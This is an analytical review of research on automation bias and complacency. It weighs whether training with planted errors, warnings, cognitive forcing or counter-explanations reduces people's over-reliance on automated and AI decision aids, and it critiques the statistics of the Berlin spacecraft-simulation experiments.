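Parasuraman and Manzey set out this view in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, and had treated automation bias as a decision bias, in which a person gives too much weight to an automated aid's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias also depends on attention and overlaps with complacency.

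In their model, complacency arises when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for his attention. If the aid fails to report a fault, he misses it too. If the aid gives a wrong diagnosis, he may follow it because he never took in the readings that contradict it. The strength of this effect depends on the person, the situation and the aid.

People can over-rely on an aid without holding a false belief about it. A driver who knows his satnav is sometimes wrong can still miss a road sign while talking to a passenger.

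### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In the review's abstract, Parasuraman and Manzey also claim that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The evidence supports a weaker claim. If theirs were literally true, neither remedy would help much.

The clearest evidence on instructions is Skitka's second experiment, in which participants who were taught about over-reliance and ordered to verify made only about a third fewer commission errors.

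The claim about training is harder to defend, because two papers Manzey co-wrote in 2008 contain evidence against it. According to a later summary by Manzey and colleagues, between 21 and 75 percent of participants made a commission error, and those who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. So Manzey had evidence before the review appeared that one kind of training improved checking. He and Parasuraman may have meant only that training can't eliminate the bias. The 2010 review's full argument was probably less pessimistic than that line of the abstract, because Manzey and colleagues cited it in 2012 to support their suggestion that operator training should take account of experience with failures.

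Parasuraman and Manzey also report that experts show both complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These findings are weak evidence against practice with planted errors, because experts who use a reliable aid see almost entirely correct output, and defenders of planted errors blame that kind of experience for over-reliance.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* still lists exposure to failures, lessons about automation bias and prompts to verify among the remedies that have had little success. That assessment is fair for prompts, which made no difference in Skitka's experiment, but too pessimistic about exposure to failures.

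### What the aids changed

The experiment with the wrong nineteenth diagnosis provides better evidence for the attention view. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose every fault by hand and tested their knowledge before letting them continue. On another day, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. While handling faults, they also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, about twice a minute.

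Fourteen students worked by hand throughout. The other 42 had an aid in the three middle blocks and worked by hand in the first and last. Their aids all gave the same diagnoses but differed in how much of the remaining work they did:

| What the aid did, for 14 students each | Average time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range during faults | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
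|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 |
| Gave a diagnosis and listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 |
| Gave both, and carried out the actions once the student confirmed | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 |

The aids were clearly useful. In the first block, when everyone worked by hand, the groups' first repair orders were right 81 to 87 percent of the time. In the three blocks when aids were available, the groups with an aid were right about 100 percent of the time, while the group without one averaged 91 percent. Students with an aid also found faults faster and reported less workload, and workload fell most for those whose aid carried out the repairs.

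Those students were also quickest to identify faults, although their aid's diagnoses were no better or faster than those of the other two. They saved time by accepting the diagnoses sooner, in part by skipping checks on the hardest faults. Across all three aids, students made 97.6 percent of the necessary checks when a fault required them to read two gauges, and 93.1 percent when it required three or four. They completed 91.1 percent of the steps for the most complex faults, which required them to read two gauges and intervene in the system twice to see which of two possible diagnoses was right.

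Most of the decline on these complex faults came from the group whose aid carried out the repairs. These students usually read the gauges but skipped the interventions. The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the other groups faced the same effort and did more of the checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students who never had to carry out a repair also lost the habit of intervening when they checked a diagnosis.

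Yet the group that checked least did not make the most commission errors. Five of its members followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Something other than skipped checks must have caused many of the errors.

A shortage of time or attention doesn't explain these errors well either. The students without an aid had the same extra tasks and reported a higher workload, yet 13 of the 14 identified the fault. The students with an aid seem to have had spare attention that they didn't use. Because Manzey and colleagues gave everyone the same extra tasks, the experiment cannot show whether a heavier load would have caused more errors.

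*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though their errors seemed larger under pressure. This gives little support to the idea that people follow bad advice mainly because they are too busy, but the researchers had too little usable data for more than descriptive statistics, and hurrying is different from doing several tasks at once.

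### Looking but not seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a necessary check. If a remedy had persuaded all 42 students who had an aid to make every check, but had not changed how they read the gauges, it would have prevented at most 7 errors. The error rate would have fallen from 43 percent to no lower than 26 percent.

Manzey and colleagues call what happened to the other 11 "looking but not seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

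Their evidence is that only the students who caught the error slowed down when the gauges contradicted the aid. Both groups had spent about the same time per gauge during the correct diagnoses, so the students who caught the error were not simply slower readers. If the others had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, they would probably have slowed down too. Their steady pace suggests that most of them never noticed it.

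Students who had used an aid could still read the gauges. When they had to work by hand again in the last block, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster.

However, noticing a contradiction makes people slow down, so the extra time may be a result of catching the error rather than its cause. The timing evidence therefore shows who noticed, but not why the others didn't. They may have stopped processing what they saw, or they may have expected a certain reading and seen what they expected. The follow-up experiment, in which the researchers asked students what they had seen, gives some support to the second explanation. Three students who had opened all the gauges and followed the wrong diagnosis reported the standard nitrogen flow that the diagnosis implied, when the actual flow was much lower.

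This weakens the contrast between attention and belief. Someone who expects the gauges to agree with the aid holds a belief about the aid, and that belief may be why he reads them carelessly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. If expectations direct attention, a remedy that changes them could still work, provided the change lasts until people look at the gauges.

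### Making checks easier

If people give less attention to checking, designers can try to make each check require less. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), give the example of an AI that reports that there is a way through a maze. Without further help, the user must solve the maze himself to find out whether that is true. If the AI highlights its path, he only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

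Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), found that highlighting explanations like these reduced over-reliance in hard maze tasks, compared with showing the AI's answer alone. But Fok and Weld point out that mazes are unusual. In medical applications or predictions of reoffending, an explanation typically lists the features that most influenced the AI. Such a list describes how the AI reached its answer but doesn't give the user a way to confirm that the answer is right.

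Telling people how confident an automated aid is doesn't give them a way to check its advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which people managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, with no other task to do at the same time. Greater transparency helped them use the aid's advice more accurately, but information about its confidence did not. The researchers suggest that confidence information might matter more to people with competing tasks, who feel they have less time to verify the advice.

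Easier checks would probably have helped the seven students who skipped some. The other 11 had already made the checks, so they needed a display that made the contradiction hard to miss. It might show the flow expected from the diagnosis next to the actual flow and mark any difference.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept the advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes versions in which the user has to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. Deciding first is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency for an initial suggestion to pull a person's judgement towards it. It would have required the students on the spacecraft to read the gauges without knowing what the aid predicted they would show, as the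 group without an aid did.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations. However, people rated the most effective designs lowest, so an employer may find it hard to keep them in use. The designs also mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, so those who most need a push to think may gain least.

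Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people used AI to help with writing and judged whether its output contained errors. Those given "what-if" prompts had the highest estimated accuracy, but those prompted about assumptions, with or without what-if questions, were less accurate than people given no prompts. Few of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant. A badly chosen prompt may just take up attention that people need for the evidence.

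### Giving reasons why the advice may be wrong

An aid can also present reasons against its own advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested such counter-explanations on lay people answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Participants worked through 30 problems each. For each one, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's prediction and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

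The researchers looked at cases where the participant first disagreed with the assistant and the assistant was wrong, and measured over-reliance as the share of those cases in which the participant switched to the assistant's answer. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. This suggests that beliefs about an aid matter, although people who report high trust may differ in other ways too.

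In one condition, participants saw a counter-explanation whenever their last trust rating was above 8. For example, in the case of a child with a suspected throat infection, the assistant kept its answer of acute laryngitis but pointed out that pain around the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 percent, compared with no intervention. Each condition had 30 participants for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

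Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw one with every answer. In the version where the assistant overstated its confidence, participants who always saw them did worse when their trust was high than participants who never saw them. The word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment had the same weakness, because it appeared on every directive.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried making participants with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. This fits the attention view well, because the pause gave participants time to think but no new information about the assistant or the problem.

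In a final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. Half of them saw counter-explanations when their trust was high and supporting explanations when it was low. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4 percent in this group and 56.4 percent in the other. Everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, so deciding first evidently leaves a lot of over-reliance in place, at least among people who trust the AI and are unsure of the answer.

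These results may not carry over to very reliable aids. The simulated assistant was wrong 29 or 36 percent of the time, so participants met around ten errors in 30 problems and learned of each one immediately. The experiment therefore tested counter-explanations on people who had already seen the assistant fail, rather than on people facing a first failure after 18 correct diagnoses. The method also depends on knowing when trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask participants about their trust after every problem, and none of their five methods for inferring trust from the interaction reliably identified when it was high.

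People can ignore reasons as they can ignore gauges. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the researchers offered participants evidence for and against each option. Only 62.6 percent looked at both sides in every round, and participants' descriptions of how they decided did not differ markedly from those in the other conditions.

### Whether planted errors can restore attention

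Defenders of planted errors can accept much of the attention view and still recommend them. A trainee who discovers a planted error learns that the aid can fail, and he also practices comparing a reading with the diagnosis and noticing that they conflict, which the 11 students failed to do. A warning gives him no such practice. He may also find the gauges more worth reading once he has used one to catch an error.

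The lasting rise in checking after an early failure in the follow-up experiment offers some support. But the checking measure counted the gauges students opened, and opening gauges did not keep the 11 from going wrong. Students who had met an early failure also did not take reliably longer to check a diagnosis than those who hadn't, so the timing gives no sign that they read more carefully. Total time is a crude measure, however, since a careful reader may need extra time only when something is wrong.

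The attention model also suggests that training may not carry over to the workplace, because it does not remove the other tasks that compete for an operator's attention. Someone who catches a planted error in a quiet classroom may miss a real one while answering a phone and watching three other systems. If the model is right, trainees should practice with planted errors while doing the side tasks they will have at work.

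An experiment could test whether planted errors restore attention. Researchers would train one group with planted errors and another without. At the first real failure, they would count commission errors by people who skipped a gauge separately from those by people who opened every gauge and still followed the aid. If planted errors only make people check more, the whole improvement should come from fewer skipped gauges. If they restore attention, fewer people should look at the contradicting gauge and miss what it shows.

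## Experiments that compare the two directly

The closest studies to that experiment are three from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. Researchers warned every participant that an automated aid could fail, but let only some of them see it fail before the main test. Five publications between 2006 and 2012 report these experiments, so counting publications would overstate the evidence. Altogether 136 people took part, 88 of them in the last experiment.

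### The task and the aid

The Berlin researchers simulated their spacecraft with versions of AutoCAMS, a program developed from one that Hockey and colleagues had built to study how stress affects complex work.

Its gauges and graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each one disappears after ten seconds. This gives the researchers a record of every reading an operator asked to see.

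The aid, called AFIRA, raises an alarm when something goes wrong and displays a diagnosis of the fault. It can fail to raise an alarm, or it can give the wrong diagnosis. An operator catches a missed fault by looking at the gauges while everything seems fine, and a wrong diagnosis by opening the right gauges after the alarm. Researchers can measure these two habits separately.

### Wrong diagnoses during practice

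Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported the first experiment at a conference in 2006 and published a journal article in 2008. The conference paper and the article very probably describe the same 24 people. Their designs and main results match, and when the laboratory later reviewed its own work, it cited the article but not the conference paper, which would be strange if the paper reported a separate experiment.

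In the experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, both groups heard that the aid might fail, and one group also saw wrong diagnoses during practice. That group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test that followed.

Bahner and colleagues credit the practice only with better checking, not with fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues likewise call the experiment the first evidence that seeing failures affects how people verify an aid's advice. They report that 21 percent of participants, or five of the 24, followed a wrong diagnosis.

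Five errors are too few to compare two groups. If each group had 12 members and planted errors had no effect, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as four errors in the warning-only group and one in the other about one time in three. Only a split of five to none would have looked reliable, and only barely. So this experiment supports the claim that planted errors increase checking, but it does not show whether they reduce errors.

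Although they had not set out to test this, the researchers also noticed that people who had met wrong diagnoses in practice did not look at the gauges any more often between alarms. These people had become suspicious of the aid's diagnoses but apparently still trusted it to sound an alarm when something was wrong.

### Missed faults during practice

Bahner and colleagues designed their own experiment to test whether the reverse was also true. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. Both groups then took a test with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

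To measure how closely people watched the system when the aid was silent, the researchers counted the readings each person opened in the two minutes before a fault. Over the first nine faults, the group whose practice included faults the aid missed opened 19.06 readings a minute, and the group that was only warned opened 14.43. That is about a third more, but the evidence is weak because chance alone would produce a difference this large almost 5 percent of the time.

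The difference in errors was much larger. The researchers counted an omission error if a person did not acknowledge the fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range.

| Omission errors | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault in the test | 80% | 18.2% |
| Second missed fault in the test | 22.2% | 18.2% |

These percentages do not fit the number of people in the experiment. The researchers excluded one participant, leaving 23, so one group had 12 members and the other 11. No whole number of people out of 11 or 12 makes 80 percent, but 8 out of 10 does. The 22.2 percent must be 2 out of 9, and the 18.2 percent must be 2 out of 11. The counts therefore cover 21 people at the first missed fault and 20 at the second, and Bahner and colleagues do not account for the others.

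The experiment was so small that the two missing people could affect the result. For the cases that the researchers counted, a difference as large as the one at the first missed fault would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. This would rise to about 4 percent if both missing people had behaved in the way least favourable to planted errors. The result holds in both cases, but its size is very uncertain. The gap is 62 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from 19 to 81.

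How practice reduces errors is also less clear than it seems. If people caught the first missed fault because they watched the gauges more, they should have opened more readings beforehand than people who did not catch it, but Bahner and colleagues found no such difference. The study may have had too few people to detect one, or people may have differed in how well they took in the readings they opened, which mouse clicks do not measure.

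### Each failure taught its own lesson

Encountering missed faults in practice had no measurable effect on how people treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of participants followed it, with about equal numbers from each group.

The comparison of commission errors is weaker than it seems, because the wrong diagnosis came last. By then the warning-only group had also been through two missed faults, so both groups had experienced the aid failing. The comparison of checking is cleaner, since it covers the nine faults before the aid failed in the test. The 74 percent is remarkable whichever group people were in, because the aid had failed to raise an alarm on the fault immediately before, and most people had caught it. They then accepted its next diagnosis, usually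 without opening everything they needed to check it.

Set beside the earlier experiment, the pattern is nearly symmetrical:

| Failures that people met in practice | Checking diagnoses after an alarm | Watching the gauges between alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | More thorough | No reliable change |
| Missed faults | No reliable change | About a third more readings opened |

Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can tell a device's functions apart and trust each one separately. They contrast this with Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Their conclusion implies that trainees should see every main function of an aid fail.

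The finding of "no reliable change" deserves some caution, because an experiment with groups of 11 or 12 people would detect only a large effect. Some distrust may have spread undetected. The two symmetrical results make the conclusion more believable than either would alone, although one of them comes from an exploratory analysis. Any distrust that did spread was too weak to stop 17 of 23 people from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

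Over the first nine faults, the people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it. A remedy that made people check diagnoses more might therefore have helped, but practice with missed faults was the wrong remedy for this error.

### One early failure among 88 students

Reichenbach and colleagues published the third experiment in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues published it again in 2012, alongside the experiment in which the nineteenth diagnosis was wrong. Both papers report the same results from the same 88 engineering students.

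The students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and only those who passed a 45-minute test on another day could continue. They then used the aid in a short practice run, in which it was always right. In this version, the aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Everyone heard the laboratory's usual warning and instruction to cross-check.

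For half of the students, the session then opened with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. The other half had the same runs of correct diagnoses, but no wrong one at the start. All the students expected five half-hour blocks of work, so they could not guess when the last fault was coming.

The early failure came after practice, in what the students took to be the real session, so practice itself included no planted error. The experiment tests the active part of the remedy, which is the effect of a failure on people who have already heard a warning, but it does not test a training course.

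| Students who followed the last, wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Warning and an early wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the only one of the three experiments that shows a fall in commission errors. Almost all the difference comes from the students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses. After 20, the count was three errors against two. This pattern is consistent with the benefit fading but does not establish that it did, because the gaps after 5 and 20 diagnoses do not differ reliably from each other.

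The researchers compared checking only among the 44 students in the longer sessions. Those who had encountered an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the gauges they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0 percent. Missing one gauge can be enough to miss an error, so even a small gap in checking could produce a noticeable gap in errors. For example, if a diagnosis takes three gauges and students skip gauges at random, those who open 92.0 percent will miss at least one gauge on 22 percent of faults, compared with 8 percent for those who open 97.4 percent. Real students probably do not skip gauges at random, so these figures only illustrate the possible effect.

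Trust changed more than checking did. Among students who saw an early failure, trust recovered but never reached the level of those who had seen only correct diagnoses. When the latter group saw their first failure at the end, their trust dropped to slightly below where it had started. The students seeing their second failure lost less trust, perhaps because they learned little new from it.

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's last diagnosis, five had opened every necessary gauge, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. This fits the idea that some people look at a gauge without taking it in, although a reading is also easier to remember once someone has noticed that it contradicts the aid.

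Neither paper reports which of the 11 had met the early failure, so it is impossible to tell whether that failure stopped people from skipping gauges or made them read the gauges more carefully. A breakdown would not have settled this, because the students who had met an early failure made only two errors in total.

### A warning against a warning with errors

Everyone in the Berlin experiments had heard a warning, so the results can show that practice with planted errors adds to the effect of a warning, but not that planted errors alone work better than a warning alone. Testing that would require a group that practiced with planted errors and received no warning.

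Planted errors may well work only because of the warning. A trainee who has never heard that the aid can fail might mistake a missed fault for a bug in the simulation or for their own error. The warning may also have contributed nothing, but these experiments don't prove that warnings are useless.

The warning was also weak. It told people that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, much like the instructions that made no reliable difference in Skitka's second experiment. None of the Berlin groups had a lesson about over-reliance, which helped Skitka's crews more, or a specific warning about which faults the aid was likely to get wrong. The experiments compare planted errors with only a basic warning, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

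### What the errors told people about the aid

People who experienced failures also had different evidence about how reliable the aid was. In the practice phase of the missed-fault experiment, the aid caught all ten faults for one group and eight of ten for the other. Anyone who believes an aid misses one fault in five has good reason to watch the gauges, however they came to believe it. Among the 88 students, those who had experienced an early failure had seen one wrong diagnosis out of 6 or 21 by the last fault, while the others had seen none.

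So the benefit may come from the information the errors supplied rather than the experience of encountering them. A trainer could convey much the same information by saying, "This aid missed two of the last ten faults." If people who were told this did as well as people who encountered the two missed faults, practice with planted errors would take more effort for the same result.

In the phishing experiments, knowing the detection system's reliability did not improve people's decisions, which gives some reason to doubt that the sentence would work. But those people learned only an overall percentage. From the sentence about missed faults, people would also learn what kind of failure to expect, and the Berlin results suggest that the kind matters a great deal. An experiment could test this by adding a third group that practises with a perfect aid and reads an accurate account of the failures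 the others met.

Some of the vigilance that the Berlin researchers measured could also be a response to being in an experiment, and even that design would not rule this out. A student who sees the aid fail in a laboratory may guess that the researchers want to know whether he catches errors, and so expect more errors. An operator who meets a planted error on a training course has less reason to expect another planted error in his first week at work.

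People whose aid missed faults in practice had to find those faults without its help, and the researchers' feedback after each practice unit could show them that they had overlooked one. Bahner and colleagues mention no such feedback for the other group. Some of the trained group's later success may come from this feedback on their own performance, which a trainer could perhaps give without using an aid.

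### How precise the results are

Among the 88 students, the early failure lowered the rate of commission errors by 16 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 29 points. A 29-point reduction would make planted errors one of the most effective remedies tried so far. If the reduction were only 2.5 points, a trainer would have to put 40 people through the exercise to prevent one error at the next failure.

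The result is also close to the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Manzey and colleagues report a probability below 3 percent that chance alone would produce such a difference. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives 4.9 percent. If one more of the students who experienced an early failure had followed the last diagnosis, the difference would not have been significant on either test.

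A rough calculation shows how large an experiment should be. Suppose that the true error rates are 20 percent with a warning alone and 5 percent with an added failure, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. The number of people they need in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 72

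The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 44 people in each group, that chance falls to about 59 percent. Researchers who run experiments of that size will often miss a real effect, and when they find one they will tend to overestimate it, because only the larger differences pass the threshold. The true benefit could easily be smaller than 16 points.

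Chance is a less likely explanation for all the results together, because in each experiment people who had seen a certain failure became better at guarding against it, as the researchers had predicted. But all the evidence comes from one laboratory and one family of simulations, and Manzey was an author of every paper. No other group appears to have closely repeated any of the three experiments, though Sauer and colleagues later exposed trainees to similar failures on a related simulation.

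### Moving the first failure

The most informative result in these experiments may be the 22.2 percent error rate at the second missed fault. People who had only the warning did very badly the first time the aid missed a fault, but almost as well as the trained group the second time. The trained group's error rate was the same both times. Experiencing one failure during the test apparently reduced the warned group's over-reliance about as much as two planted failures during practice had reduced the trained group's.

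Bahner and colleagues take the closing of the gap as further evidence that failures directly change behaviour. The closing of the gap could also mean that practice with planted errors only moves people's first failure from live work into a classroom, without making them better operators in the long run.

If the percentages from the test held for 100 operators, 80 would overlook the first fault the aid missed with only a warning, and 18 would overlook it after practice with planted errors. At the next missed fault, the figures would be 22 and 18. The practice would prevent about 62 errors on the first occasion and about 4 on the second. The second estimate is based on only 20 people, so the real gap at that point could be much wider.

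The 88-student experiment also fits this view. Neither paper reports how many students followed the wrong diagnosis that opened the session. If a fifth did, as in the groups that met their first failure at the end, that would be about nine students. Adding the two who went wrong later gives eleven errors, compared with nine among the students who met only one failure. On that assumption, the early failure made errors happen sooner without reducing their total number, which is useful only if errors do less harm at that earlier point.

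Simulator training is well worth it when an operator's first missed fault on the job could poison a crew. Missed faults would often do much less harm. If one would only waste ten minutes of an accountant's time, he can learn the same lesson at his desk, and training him in advance saves just those ten minutes.

This reasoning assumes that people find out about their first live failure. Most of the warned group must have realised that the aid had missed a fault, because they improved so much by the next one. Where errors stay hidden, people could go through many failures without learning from them. Planted errors might then be far more useful than the Berlin results suggest, because a trainer can reveal them afterwards.

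Experience with one kind of failure also doesn't seem to prepare most people for another. By the end of the missed-fault experiment, every participant had seen the aid fail to report a fault at least twice, but none had seen it give a wrong diagnosis. When it first gave one, about three-quarters of them followed it. If a course includes only missed faults, trainees will still encounter their first wrong diagnosis at work.

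## Whether the effect extends to other errors and lasts

In the Berlin laboratory's missed-fault experiment, practice taught people to watch for missed faults, but most still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Another research group later found a similar weakness after a longer course and a week's break.

### Practice with one failure, a test with another

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. An automatic tool detected, diagnosed and repaired faults. It worked perfectly for one group, detected faults but tended to misdiagnose them for another, and tended to miss them for the third. A week later, everyone worked with the simulation for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure.

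This design compares all three kinds of practice, which the Berlin experiments did not. It also includes a week's break to test whether any effect of the practice lasts from the course to the job.

People who had practised with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they met a wrong diagnosis, and their practice may explain why. During practice, the facility had sometimes failed to report a fault, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. They had good reason to trust its diagnoses, but not to assume that all was well when it reported nothing. A course that plants only missed faults also gives trainees a run of correct diagnoses, which is the experience that planted errors are supposed to interrupt. The result does not show that planting the wrong kind of error is worse than planting none, because "very high" need not mean higher than among people whose facility had always worked.

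In summarising their results, Sauer and colleagues do not mention any advantage of practice with wrong diagnoses over practice with a reliable facility. They conclude only that experiencing failures in training has some consequences. This is mildly discouraging, since a large fall in commission errors would have been the most useful finding for trainers.

But the experiment could easily have missed a large drop in errors. Suppose each group had 15 members, and 12 followed a wrong diagnosis after reliable practice but only 6 did after practice with wrong diagnoses. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time, so even halving the errors would not have met the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

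### Wrong advice and missing advice

Sauer and colleagues also found that automation bias led to many more errors when the facility misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had compared similar failures more cleanly. Participants ran a simulated environmental process, some with a decision aid and some without. The aid gave perfect advice for several trials, so people came to depend on it. Then, without notice, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

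Everyone in the comparison was experiencing a failure for the first time, so nobody had learned from an earlier one. According to Wickens and colleagues, previous research on decision aids had confounded the type of error with how much people expected it.

When the aid was right, people diagnosed problems faster and more accurately, and their workload was lower. Missing advice and wrong advice each undid some of this, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When advice was missing, people took longer and lost a little accuracy. They still had to work out an answer themselves, whereas people given wrong advice already had one and needed to notice a reason to doubt it.

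This ranking probably holds only when people can tell there is a problem without the aid. On the simulated spacecraft, the aid was also the alarm, and most people who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

For aids that only raise alarms, Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms cause more trouble than misses. False alarms also seem to spread distrust more widely. In an experiment, 32 undergraduates did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms affected both how they responded to its alarms and how much they relied on it when it was silent, while an aid prone to misses seemed to affect only the latter. So experience with one kind of error can change how people respond to an aid where the other kind is the risk. But false alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did, so they are a poor way to make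 people generally suspicious of an aid.

If a trainer has time for only one planted error, it should probably be wrong advice when the aid makes recommendations, and a missed fault when people rely on the aid to detect faults.

### Knowing the failures in advance

To choose planted errors well, trainers have to know how the aid fails. If a hospital has used the same prescribing software for years, trainers can look through the hospital's incident records. They might find that the software sometimes misses a dangerous combination of drugs, sometimes warns about a harmless one, and sometimes suggests the wrong dose. If people learn about each failure separately, the course needs at least three planted errors.

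Practice may need to include many more kinds of error than the two the experiments distinguish, missed faults and wrong diagnoses. The experiments do not show whether people treat narrower kinds of error within these two as separate. A nurse who has caught a wrong dose for a child, for example, might be no more careful about doses for patients with kidney disease. If the lessons are that narrow, no course of reasonable length could cover them all.

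A software update may also remove the errors that staff practised with and introduce others. Staff would then keep making checks that no longer find anything, and the first error of a new type would again be a first failure. Trainers could plant the new errors only after somebody had discovered them, perhaps because one had been missed with a real patient.

In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argues that people respond especially badly to a first failure because it is totally unexpected. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the automation behaved differently from how its users understood it to work.

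His own remedy is to show people the information the aid uses. He describes experiments in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had a side view that showed altitude, in addition to the usual map-like radar display. The first failure harmed their performance much less than that of the other participants.

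Designing such a display doesn't require a list of the aid's mistakes, which is an advantage over planted errors when a system changes. Designers must still anticipate what information users will need to catch errors. The side view helped because the conflicts involved climbing and descending aircraft, and it would presumably have been little help with an error about something it did not show.

### How long the protection lasts

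The effect of a planted error could fade over time as people forget the error. It could also fade as they use the aid more, because seeing correct output may undo what the error taught them.

The week's break in the experiment by Sauer and colleagues mainly tests forgetting, since participants presumably had no access to the simulation in between. Practice had given the three groups different levels of trust, and these differences disappeared during the test. Forgetting may explain only some of this, or even none, because everyone met failures in the test, which gave people who had practised with a perfect facility a reason to trust it less.

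A simple model shows how unlearning might work. Suppose that each correct output closes 5 percent of the distance between a user's trust and complete trust. If a planted error has made one user less trusting than another, each correct output also shrinks the gap between them by 5 percent:

gap after n correct outputs = starting gap × 0.95^n

If each correct output removes 5 percent of the remaining gap, about half of the gap is left after 14 correct outputs and about 8 percent after 50. A doctor who consults an aid ten times a day would reach 50 in a working week, while an operator whose plant has one fault a week would take almost a year. The 5 percent is invented, but any fixed percentage leads to the same advice. If unlearning is the main problem, employers should schedule refresher training by how often people use the aid, with the most frequent users retrained soonest.

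*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews experiments that support the model's assumption that trust rises after an aid succeeds. In one, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. The participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump developed a fault on trials 26 and 40.

People may keep checking an automated system after their distrust of it fades, as the Berlin students who saw an early failure did. However, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey followed those students for only 20 correct diagnoses, which a busy doctor would see in two days.

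Another process-control experiment gives more reason for doubt. Forty people trained for three hours with a system that was either fully or 50 percent reliable, then took a two-and-a-half-hour test with one that was either fully or 60 percent reliable. The type of training had no strong effect on performance or complacency, but people were complacent when the test system was highly reliable. If training with a system that fails half the time has so little effect, one or two planted errors may have even less. However, participants could choose among six levels of automation, so they could respond to an unreliable system by choosing a lower level instead of checking it more.

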